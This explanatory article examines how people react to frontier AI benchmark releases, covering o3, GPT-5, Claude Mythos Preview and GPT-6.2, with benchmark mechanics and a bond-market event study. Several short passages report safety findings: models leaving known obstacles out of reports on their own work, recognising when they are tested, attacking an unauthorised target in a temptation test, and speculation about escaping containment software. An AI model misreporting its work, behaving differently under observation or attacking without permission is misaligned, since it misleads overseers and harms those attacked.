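# How Audiences and Experts Judge the Benchmark Results of New Frontier AI Models

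## What is announced on release day, and who responds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest measured ability at the time of its release. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and publish test scores with each release. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI models. Within hours, some readers call the new model a breakthrough and others call it a disappointment or a danger, often after reading the same table of scores.

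TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists five announcements in ten days. By its dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

### From the launch post to the corrections

A release usually starts with a launch post on the developer's website. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, is typical. It opens with the best numbers (98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks), continues with praise from customers, and ends with a forty-row table of scores for six models. Many cells hold only a dash, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in only eight rows. Developers choose which tests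 to print, but OpenAI included some on which a competitor did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

The developer publishes a system card alongside the post, reporting its tests of the model and the model's risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long. It covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), false statements, attempts to get round restrictions, and how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. It also covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Bad news tends to appear in the system card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes two admissions by OpenAI that a table of ability scores would not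 show: the two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and OpenAI had adjusted their refusals after it saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

Outside testers often publish on the same day, and some of them see the model beforehand. OpenAI's September post included a comment on Astra's results from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis published its own results for GPT-6.2 on launch day. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on the company's composite index, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. On the company's separate index of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by themselves), GPT-6.2 Astra made no gain, and Sol fell three points below its predecessor.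 OpenAI's announcement that day, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, included the heading "A new standard for professional work".

Early press reports mostly repeat the developer's claims. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) led with OpenAI president Greg Brockman's view that the model was a "generational leap" and might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeated in its headline OpenAI's claim to beat Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. But the article also reported that OpenAI had compared the two models at different settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

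Ten days after the GPT-6.2 launch, thezvi gathered users' reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and judged them mostly negative. Every, a company with a team of thirty and early access to new models, reported that nobody there who tried Astra had switched back to it. But several people who work on mathematics were delighted, including one who said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with another model. These are self-selected anecdotes, and thezvi, who has his own opinions, chose which to include. But they cover things the launch tables leave out, such as whether the model does what its user meant.

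New assessments keep appearing for weeks after the launch. Nine days after it, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering, which fits the flat coding result from launch day. The model may change too. One user in thezvi's collection found Astra "basically unusable at first" and good after an update. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish press report, describes a further version, dated 23 November, that OpenAI put into ordinary ChatGPT conversations simply as GPT-6.2. OpenAI also keeps a change log at the head of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the card can be revised too.

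Sometimes a model's score changes because the index does. OpenAI's September post gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in the index. On the new version 5, the same model scored 57, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 62. A reader who compared that 62 with the 61.2 from September would see almost no progress, although the gain on version 5 was five points.

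### How a test becomes a percentage

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks. It has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The tester sends the model each question with instructions for formatting the reply, and a small program extracts the letter the model chose. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. A model that answers 190 questions correctly scores 96.0%, the result OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. The effective baseline is about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

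OpenAI's table lists its older GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6% on the same test. No whole number of correct answers produces that score (187 right makes 94.4%, and 188 makes 94.9%), so it is presumably an average. Models answer somewhat differently each time, and testers usually run a test like this 8 to 32 times and take the mean, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results.

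Percentages on different benchmarks can measure different things, so equal scores may not be comparable. Coding benchmarks typically run the model's program against automatic checks, and a second AI model often grades free-form answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, OpenAI reported a measure that gives partial credit. On a test of spreadsheet analysis, it reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, which is a much stricter standard than requiring only one correct attempt.

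### What sits behind the name in the table

The models discussed here are reasoning models, which developers have trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Geekweek, OpenAI does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so the model learns to try several approaches and catch its own mistakes. Longer chains take more time and money, so developers offer a setting called reasoning effort that controls how much computation the model uses on a task, with levels such as "high", "xhigh" and "max".

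One model thus has several scores. OpenAI notes under its September tables that each figure is the highest at any effort level, which is a reasonable way to show what a model can do but a poor guide to what a subscriber will ordinarily get. The effort level may also change the ranking. thezvi points out that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at "max", but at "xhigh" it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra.

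A second ingredient is the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), the software around a model during a test. A language model by itself only takes in text or images and puts out text. To fix a bug or play through a puzzle, it needs software that calls it repeatedly, shows it the current state, carries out its commands and decides what to keep from earlier steps. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, by sshh, therefore treats a score as a function of four inputs (model, settings, harness and scoring). Changing the harness alone may change the score considerably. For example, thezvi quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 as 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another.

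### Hidden questions and worn-out tests

Anyone can download a public test set, so the questions, sometimes with their answers, can end up in the data a developer uses to train its next model. This is called contamination, and it means a model's score may partly reflect memorization. Test makers usually address this by keeping the questions or the answers private. Artificial Analysis says that private tests make up 60% of version 5 of its index, the first time they have been the majority.

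Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a private benchmark, so readers have to trust the people who hold them. One of the index's private coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0, comes from the software company Cognition, whose head of research praises GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's September post. Nothing suggests that this affected any score.

Even a clean benchmark can saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. GPQA Diamond has saturated. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test under "legacy evaluations". Scores still vary widely on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of research work at the command line, where the five models with scores range from 21.4% to 64.6%. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates"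 three benchmarks. That is an achievement, but it also means those benchmarks will be of little use for judging the next model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

Two measures try to outlast the individual tests, and both come up constantly in arguments about new models.

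A model's time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR takes tasks with known human completion times, fits a curve of the model's success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. These are mostly software tasks, as sshh stresses. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep running.

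The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when $C$ and $D$ match. They then look for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This puts two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, but it assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say outright is not the case.

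### Who has to decide something

Users have the smallest decision to make. They choose which model to open for the next job and can switch within minutes. Many divide their work between models. One person in thezvi's collection tries every problem on the cheaper Sol first and uses Astra only when Sol fails. Buyers, who build products on a model or pay for thousands of staff to use one, commit for longer and care about price at a given quality. For them, the most useful finding in the Artificial Analysis report may well have been that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Journalists must decide within hours, mostly from the developer's figures, whether there is a story and whose description of the model to print.

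Investors care about the scores only as far as they affect earnings, so a rival's release the following week or a 20% price cut, like the one OpenAI made with GPT-6.2 Astra, can matter more to them than a record score. Forecasters have to say whether the results change their predicted dates for future capabilities. Safety researchers need to know which dangerous abilities are new and whether the tests for them still work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes every reassuring result a little harder to trust. Governments must choose whether to test, restrict or leave alone a model that may already be on sale.

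### Three beliefs, and how far to move them

These people misunderstand one another partly because a release is evidence about three separate questions: how capable the model is, how fast AI is advancing, and how dangerous the model is.

GPT-6.2 Astra pulls them apart nicely. It was plainly abler than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, if not at coding. On pace the evidence was thinner. Epoch AI, as thezvi reports, put it level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and Fable had come out eight days before. OpenAI had moved up, then, while the frontier by that measure stayed where it was. (Falling cost is a kind of progress too, and someone who cares about cost could fairly take more from the same launch.)

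A model's danger depends on its conduct and safeguards as well as its abilities. OpenAI sorts its models by risk thresholds, and GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra had. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which means helping to build better AI. In a test that tempted models to attack a target they had no permission to attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, though it was much better at hacking. Safeguards can also make one model riskier to release than another with the same abilities. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is for organisations that Anthropic has verified.

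A calibrated reaction to a benchmark result is a change of belief as large as the evidence warrants. An overreaction is a larger change than that, and an underreaction is a smaller one. A person can be right that a model is better than the last one and still be badly wrong about how much better. For example, concluding from Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that machines now match people at anything new would be an overreaction, because the benchmark is one family of puzzles and the score depended on the harness. Dismissing the score as a trick of the harness would be an underreaction, because Astra still scored 70.3% with the other harness, while OpenAI's September table lists Claude Opus 5, a leading model of that summer, at 30.2%.

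Underreacting to a new model is the same kind of mistake as overreacting, though it is easy to confuse with good sense because a person who isn't impressed looks careful. A government that leaves its rules unchanged after a real jump in hacking ability could well do more harm than a company that switches models after every launch.

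## How excitement, disappointment and alarm form around one model

On release day, the developer chooses most of the evidence that everyone else reacts to. Outsiders can check it, but that often takes weeks or months, and by then many people have made up their minds.

### What people see first

Developers show few of the same benchmarks when they release models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark in the launch announcements for 139 releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found no benchmarks in 27 of the releases and 231 different benchmarks across the rest. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called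 AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

The launch posts for two models may have few tests in common, so a reader who wants to know which model is better has to rely on those few.

Some of this fragmentation has a harmless explanation. The sample includes models that make images, audio or video, and giving those a mathematics exam would be pointless. Only 35 of the 139 models were closed, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell. Developers of the others let anyone download the model. Among the closed models alone, the share of benchmarks that appeared in just one release falls to 23.7%, so benchmark choice is still fragmented near the frontier, but less than across the whole sample.

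Developers also label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a programming test, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they listed it under reasoning or skills for AI agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Baack and colleagues also counted 36 benchmarks, including ten from OpenAI, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Known faults don't seem to have deterred developers from using a test. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 60% of the exam's appearances in launch announcements came after that.

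Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work largely as "narrative devices" that help a company tell a story of progress. Their data show which benchmarks developers chose, but not why. A company might drop an old test because it has saturated, or write its own because nothing suitable exists. The study also covers only one year, and a single author assigned each benchmark to a category, though the other two reviewed the results. Still, a company that chooses which benchmarks to report could easily flatter its model if it wanted to.

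None of the benchmarks in the announcements dealt with safety. Developers may still have run safety tests, because the study left out system cards, where they usually report those results. Excitement therefore tends to start from the announcements, and alarm from the system cards.

Early access also shapes reactions. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and created its puzzles, had the results for OpenAI's o3 before the public did. Chollet published a long analysis on the day of the announcement. Such access helps readers because it gives them a number that the developer didn't produce alone, but it comes with conditions. For example, ARC Prize ran o3 at two levels of computation that OpenAI had specified. Everyone without access had to argue about the same few figures, often for months.

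An executive usually explains the figures first. Baack and colleagues cite an analysis by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. (They also cite a more forgiving study by Magalhães and Smit of newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil. It found that the papers weren't necessarily fuelling hype, although they did treat AI's impact as inevitable.)

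Most people usually hear a result as a single number, because "25% on FrontierMath" is easier to repeat than how many attempts the model had, what they cost and how many of the problems were easy. The number also spreads long before any correction. OpenAI showed the 25% result on 20 December 2024, and Epoch AI published its own test of the released model 119 days later.

### Excitement: OpenAI's o3

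OpenAI announced o3 at the end of a twelve-day series of livestreams, months before anyone could buy it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the senior vice-president of research, presented the scores. Charts recorded in Willison's live notes showed o3 scoring 96.7% on a mathematics competition, up from 83.3% for its predecessor o1, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, up from 78.0%. Two other results caused most of the excitement.

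The first came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that most people find easy but earlier language models could rarely solve. In each puzzle the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best GPT models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

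The other was FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had introduced the month before. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, and OpenAI reported that o3 scored a little over 25%.

Chollet called the ARC result "a genuine breakthrough". This carried weight because he was known for doubting that language models could handle unfamiliar problems, and he had built the test that seemed to prove him right. One forum commenter, who had found his doubts convincing, called the result "a huge update". The commenter had thought there was a fair chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would prove impossible this century, and now found it much harder to believe that it was 100 years away. That seems like a sensible reaction, because a concession from a public skeptic is stronger evidence than praise from the company.

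But Chollet had also written that he didn't think o3 was AGI. He pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on a second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would get over 95%. The model was also far more expensive than a person, who would do a puzzle for about $5. For its higher score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using about 57 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At the prices ARC Prize later applied, that came to about $4,560 per puzzle.

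Readers also corrected one another within days. The forum post *o3* first described the FrontierMath problems as "really hard" but was later updated to say that most were easier than its author had thought. About a quarter were at undergraduate or school olympiad level, half were at graduate level, and only the last quarter resembled early research. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would need several years to solve the problems, but he was talking about the hardest ones. The post also noted that OpenAI's chart had two bars for o3, a dark one at about 7% and a light one at 25%, and that OpenAI hadn't explained the difference. Its author guessed that the dark bar was for a single attempt. In the comments, one sceptic asked why this was a bigger deal than the last several times a model had beaten hard benchmarks, and suspected that o3 was generating many answers to problems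 that are easy to check.

The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public ARC training puzzles, and Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that ordinary viewers of the livestream would have thought the model took the test without preparation, as a person would. He also said that the graphs made the jump look larger than it was by leaving out rival results, including one from an MIT laboratory that fell about halfway between o1 and o3. He further objected that nobody had tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed with him about that missing comparison. Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules but objected to the impression it gave.

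In January, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, but it removed the main reason for trusting the score, which was that no developer was supposed to have access to the problems.

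OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen tried it and wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and judged the model by the quality of its answers. Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*.

The retest results came out that same week. According to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its FrontierMath result on 18 April, and the released model scored about 10%. Dataconomy (2025) gave two possible reasons for the gap, a different test setup and a different version of o3, and reported Chen's statement that the 25% had come from "aggressive" computation settings. Four days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with low reasoning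 effort and 53% with medium. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9% and 2.9% at those settings, far below even Chollet's pessimistic guess. At high effort it answered too few puzzles for ARC Prize to give it an official score.

Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, concluded from this that people should stop believing OpenAI's presentations until outsiders had vetted them. He added that OpenAI had reported 32% on FrontierMath for a smaller model, o3-mini, but Epoch AI had measured 11%.

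His advice is good, but "doesn't replicate" is too strong for the ARC scores. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, so there is little doubt that the December system solved those puzzles. OpenAI then sold a different model under the same name, one that used less computation and was tuned for chat. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because the December number was OpenAI's own.

The April results also partly supplied the comparison that Marcus and Chollet had wanted. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released o3 directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely. The released o3 still scored 53%, while most models that wrote out a single chain of reasoning scored around 30%. So a large part of the advance probably didn't come from the special training.

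Some readers thought o3 had nearly reached human flexibility, but its 3% on ARC-AGI-2, reported within days of its release, showed that it hadn't. Others treated that score as strong evidence that AGI wasn't close. Those who took it for a lasting barrier underestimated how quickly o3's successors would improve. Ten months later, in February 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1%. The most accurate judgments came from people such as Chollet, who said in December 2024 that something important had changed and that o3 was still limited.

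### Disappointment: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A week later, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* described the general view that the model was underwhelming and AI technology was close to its limits.

Much of the anger was about the product. The software meant to send each question to the right version of the model didn't work properly, usage limits were tight, and regular users missed the old model's personality. Futurism reported that they found GPT-5 "cold", and that OpenAI brought earlier models back for paying customers and promised to make the new one friendlier. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". These complaints were justified, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the pace of AI.

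The name did more damage, because GPT-4 had been much bigger and much better than GPT-3, and people expected the same again. But GPT-5 wasn't a significantly bigger model, and Transformer argued that a name like GPT-4.5 would have caused less trouble. thezvi, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, added that people were comparing it with GPT-4 while ignoring everything OpenAI had released in between. GPT-4o and the reasoning models had already delivered most of the improvement. Users who had followed those releases saw only the remaining gain in GPT-5, which was described to everyone else as all the progress since GPT-4.

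At launch, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, according to a forum post by tdko. The previous best was Grok 4 at 1 hour 50 minutes, and o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes. The gain over o3 was about 50% in just under four months, a rate of one doubling every six and a half months. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, METR had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and every few months in 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 was therefore on the long-run trend and somewhat behind the recent one.

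Epoch AI compared whole generations of models and found that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first interval lasted about 33 months and the second about 29, so the pace was similar, with the horizon doubling roughly every six months in both. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains in benchmark scores in both generations, but cautioned that it had picked tests that were prominent at the time and on which the older model did badly. Tests chosen this way are likely to show large gains wherever they exist, so the time horizons are the better evidence.

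In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, Wildeford called the model "very on-trend" and thought it should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. METR (2025) said in its progress report that summer that autonomous AI abilities may recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

The trend mostly covers software tasks with automatic scoring. In research METR published the same month, AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed cleanup before anyone could use it. The trend therefore doesn't show that people who found GPT-5 no more helpful at work than o3 were wrong.

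People who had taken *AI 2027* seriously had good reason to be disappointed by GPT-5. This widely read scenario had AI progress speeding up sharply, and tdko read its curve as requiring a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes, which was real evidence against the scenario. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) drew a much weaker conclusion than "AI has hit a wall". It lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible for 2025 hadn't appeared. It also acknowledged a reasonable case for raising the probability for 2033, since the steady trend had become easier to trust, but concluded that this didn't outweigh the bad news.

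The reaction still had political effects. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said shortly after the launch that the world might be in a "best case scenario", with the leading models clustered around similar scores and predictions of mass job losses looking overhyped. The models may well have been clustered, but companies can stay close together however fast they are all improving. Transformer feared that people like Sacks would gain a false sense of security, and events since have mostly supported that worry. Eight months after GPT-5, another company announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

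### Alarm: Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not go on general sale. Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems.

The figure that spread came from a test with the Firefox browser, in which Mythos Preview turned a known flaw into a working attack 72% of the time. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so about 1% of the time. The test was easier than it sounds because Anthropic used a copy of the browser without some of its important defences, and nearly all of the successes relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's makers had already fixed. With those two flaws removed, full successes dropped to 4.4%. Anthropic published that figure too, but it spread much less widely.

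Some commentators went beyond what Anthropic had claimed. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, inferred that a model this skilled could probably break out of any software used to contain it, though he acknowledged that this wasn't in Anthropic's reports. The inference isn't obvious, because better tools for finding flaws also help the people who build containment software, and Anthropic argued that defenders could end up with the advantage.

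The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview directly on a simulated network built for practising attacks. The model completed the attack in three of ten runs, and in six of ten in later testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten. With only ten runs, luck alone could produce a gap like the one between three and six, so it's safer to conclude that the best models could now sometimes complete the attack than to rank them by these results. AISI also found that Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend in models' hacking abilities, which is stronger evidence than one exercise because the trend covers many tasks.

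METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. METR had too few long tasks to measure such a model properly and said that values above 16 hours were unreliable. So the result is compatible with a fairly ordinary improvement and also with an enormous one. (It isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes either, because METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime.)

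That May, Marcus published an essay titled *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He has a point if the panic was about machines getting out of control or becoming generally intelligent, because none of these tests measured that, and METR's figure was too uncertain to be strong evidence. But the title doesn't fit AISI's findings on hacking. AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, had tested the model and found its hacking ability ahead of the trend.

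Many critics went further and said that the warnings were marketing. Calling a product "too dangerous to release" makes it sound powerful. Anthropic was expected to offer shares to the public before long, and investors might well pay more for a company with such a model. Nobody outside the chosen group could try the model to check whether the warnings were justified. Some suggested that it might simply not have been ready for customers.

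Defenders of Anthropic replied that companies that sell to other businesses don't usually advertise by saying their product may be dangerous. Anthropic had also published long documents about the model's faults and its own mistakes in training it, some of which outsiders could hardly have discovered. It was also turning down sales that Wiblin thought would have been enormous, given that its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement. But that growth also weakens the argument, because a company growing so fast on its existing models can afford to hold a new one back.

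It's hard to settle a dispute about motives, but we would expect different evidence under each of the two stories. AISI's independent tests found a remarkable model, and Anthropic disclosed the 4.4%. We would expect neither if the warning was only marketing. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on the practice network, and one outside analysis found that much smaller models, which anyone can download, could spot many of the same software flaws. Both findings count against the idea that Anthropic had something unique, but they don't make the situation less worrying, because if several companies have models that can do this, holding back one of them protects people for a shorter time.

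Critics can fairly say that the most dramatic figure got the most attention and the conditions behind it got little. The stronger charge, that Anthropic invented or wildly inflated the danger, looks wrong. A warning can be true and also good for business, so readers who judge warnings only by their motive will miss some true ones.

Anthropic kept to the same approach afterwards, and its split between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 is the latest example.

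### Why alarm is different from excitement

A score that disappoints a customer can alarm a security team. A company that wants an AI system to do its accounts needs it to be right nearly every time, so a 30% success rate is no use to it. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, a 30% chance of success on each becomes a 66% chance of at least one success in three. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which would lower the odds. Sceptics usually respond to an exciting demonstration by saying that the model is unreliable, but because attackers can retry, that response does little to answer an alarming one.

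Alarm is also harder to check than excitement. When people are excited about a model, they can usually try it soon, and thousands of them find its weaknesses within a week or two. Users began finding o3's weaknesses as soon as OpenAI released it. A company worried about a model keeps it from most of these people, so the evidence comes from the developer, its partners and a few official testers, who may leave out details that would help attackers. Outsiders therefore have to put more trust in fewer people when the claims are most serious.

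Finally, alarm can change the outcome people fear, which makes it harder to judge afterwards than excitement. The keenest admirers of o3 expected it to do remarkable things, and people were bound to notice eventually that it hadn't. But if a company warns of attacks, software makers repair their systems, and no attacks come, the absence of attacks doesn't show whether the warning was wrong or the repairs worked.

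## How markets, forecasters and the public have responded

Most of the reactions to o3, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview came from people who chose to write about them and who may not resemble everyone else. Bond prices, published forecasts and repeated surveys cover many people who never post about a model. But it's hard to tell whether a change in any of these measures had much to do with a particular release, let alone with its benchmark scores.

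### The bond market

An event study measures how a price changes around the dates when a certain kind of news arrived. One date proves little because other things happen in the same week. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Averaging over many dates should cancel out the effects of unrelated news, unless it tends to arrive at the same time as the news being studied. The researcher then checks how often the same number of random dates would produce an equally large average change.

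In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds. They picked 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and followed the bonds' yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

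Bonds were chosen because a Treasury bond pays the same amount whether or not AI succeeds, while Nvidia's shares might rise just because investors expect Nvidia to make more money. A bond's price depends mainly on how much investors value money later compared with money now. If they expect AI to make everyone much richer, extra money in twenty years looks less useful, so they save less and interest rates rise. If they think AI might kill everyone, saving looks less worthwhile and rates also rise. Greater uncertainty pushes rates down, because nervous people save more.

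Exciting or frightening AI news should therefore usually raise yields, and Andrews had thought growth expectations might be rising. He found the fall in yields "very, very surprising", according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

Model releases can impress or disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. They used the median predicted date for a general AI system, which would have to pass for human under hostile questioning, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, that date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the releases where the date moved earlier and changed much less around the others.

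They first ran a permutation test to see whether chance could explain this. They drew random trading dates 5,000 times, keeping the real number in each calendar year, and counted how often the random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. This assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, which might be wrong if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. So they also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real pattern of release dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. That test needs a lot of data after the last release, so it excludes models released after 7 July 2025.

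The table gives the p-values, which are roughly the chance of seeing a change this extreme if releases had no effect. They include a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
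| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall within 15 trading days is fairly good, but it is weaker for the claim that they stay down for six weeks. Over that longer period, neither test is significant at the usual 0.05 level when all 30 releases are taken together.

A clear effect in only one of the two groups, "faster" or "slower" releases, doesn't establish that the groups differ. In a third test, which addresses this more directly, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. For Treasury bonds of ten to twenty years, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 over the shorter window, which chance would rarely produce. Over the longer window it was below 0.2, which chance could easily explain.

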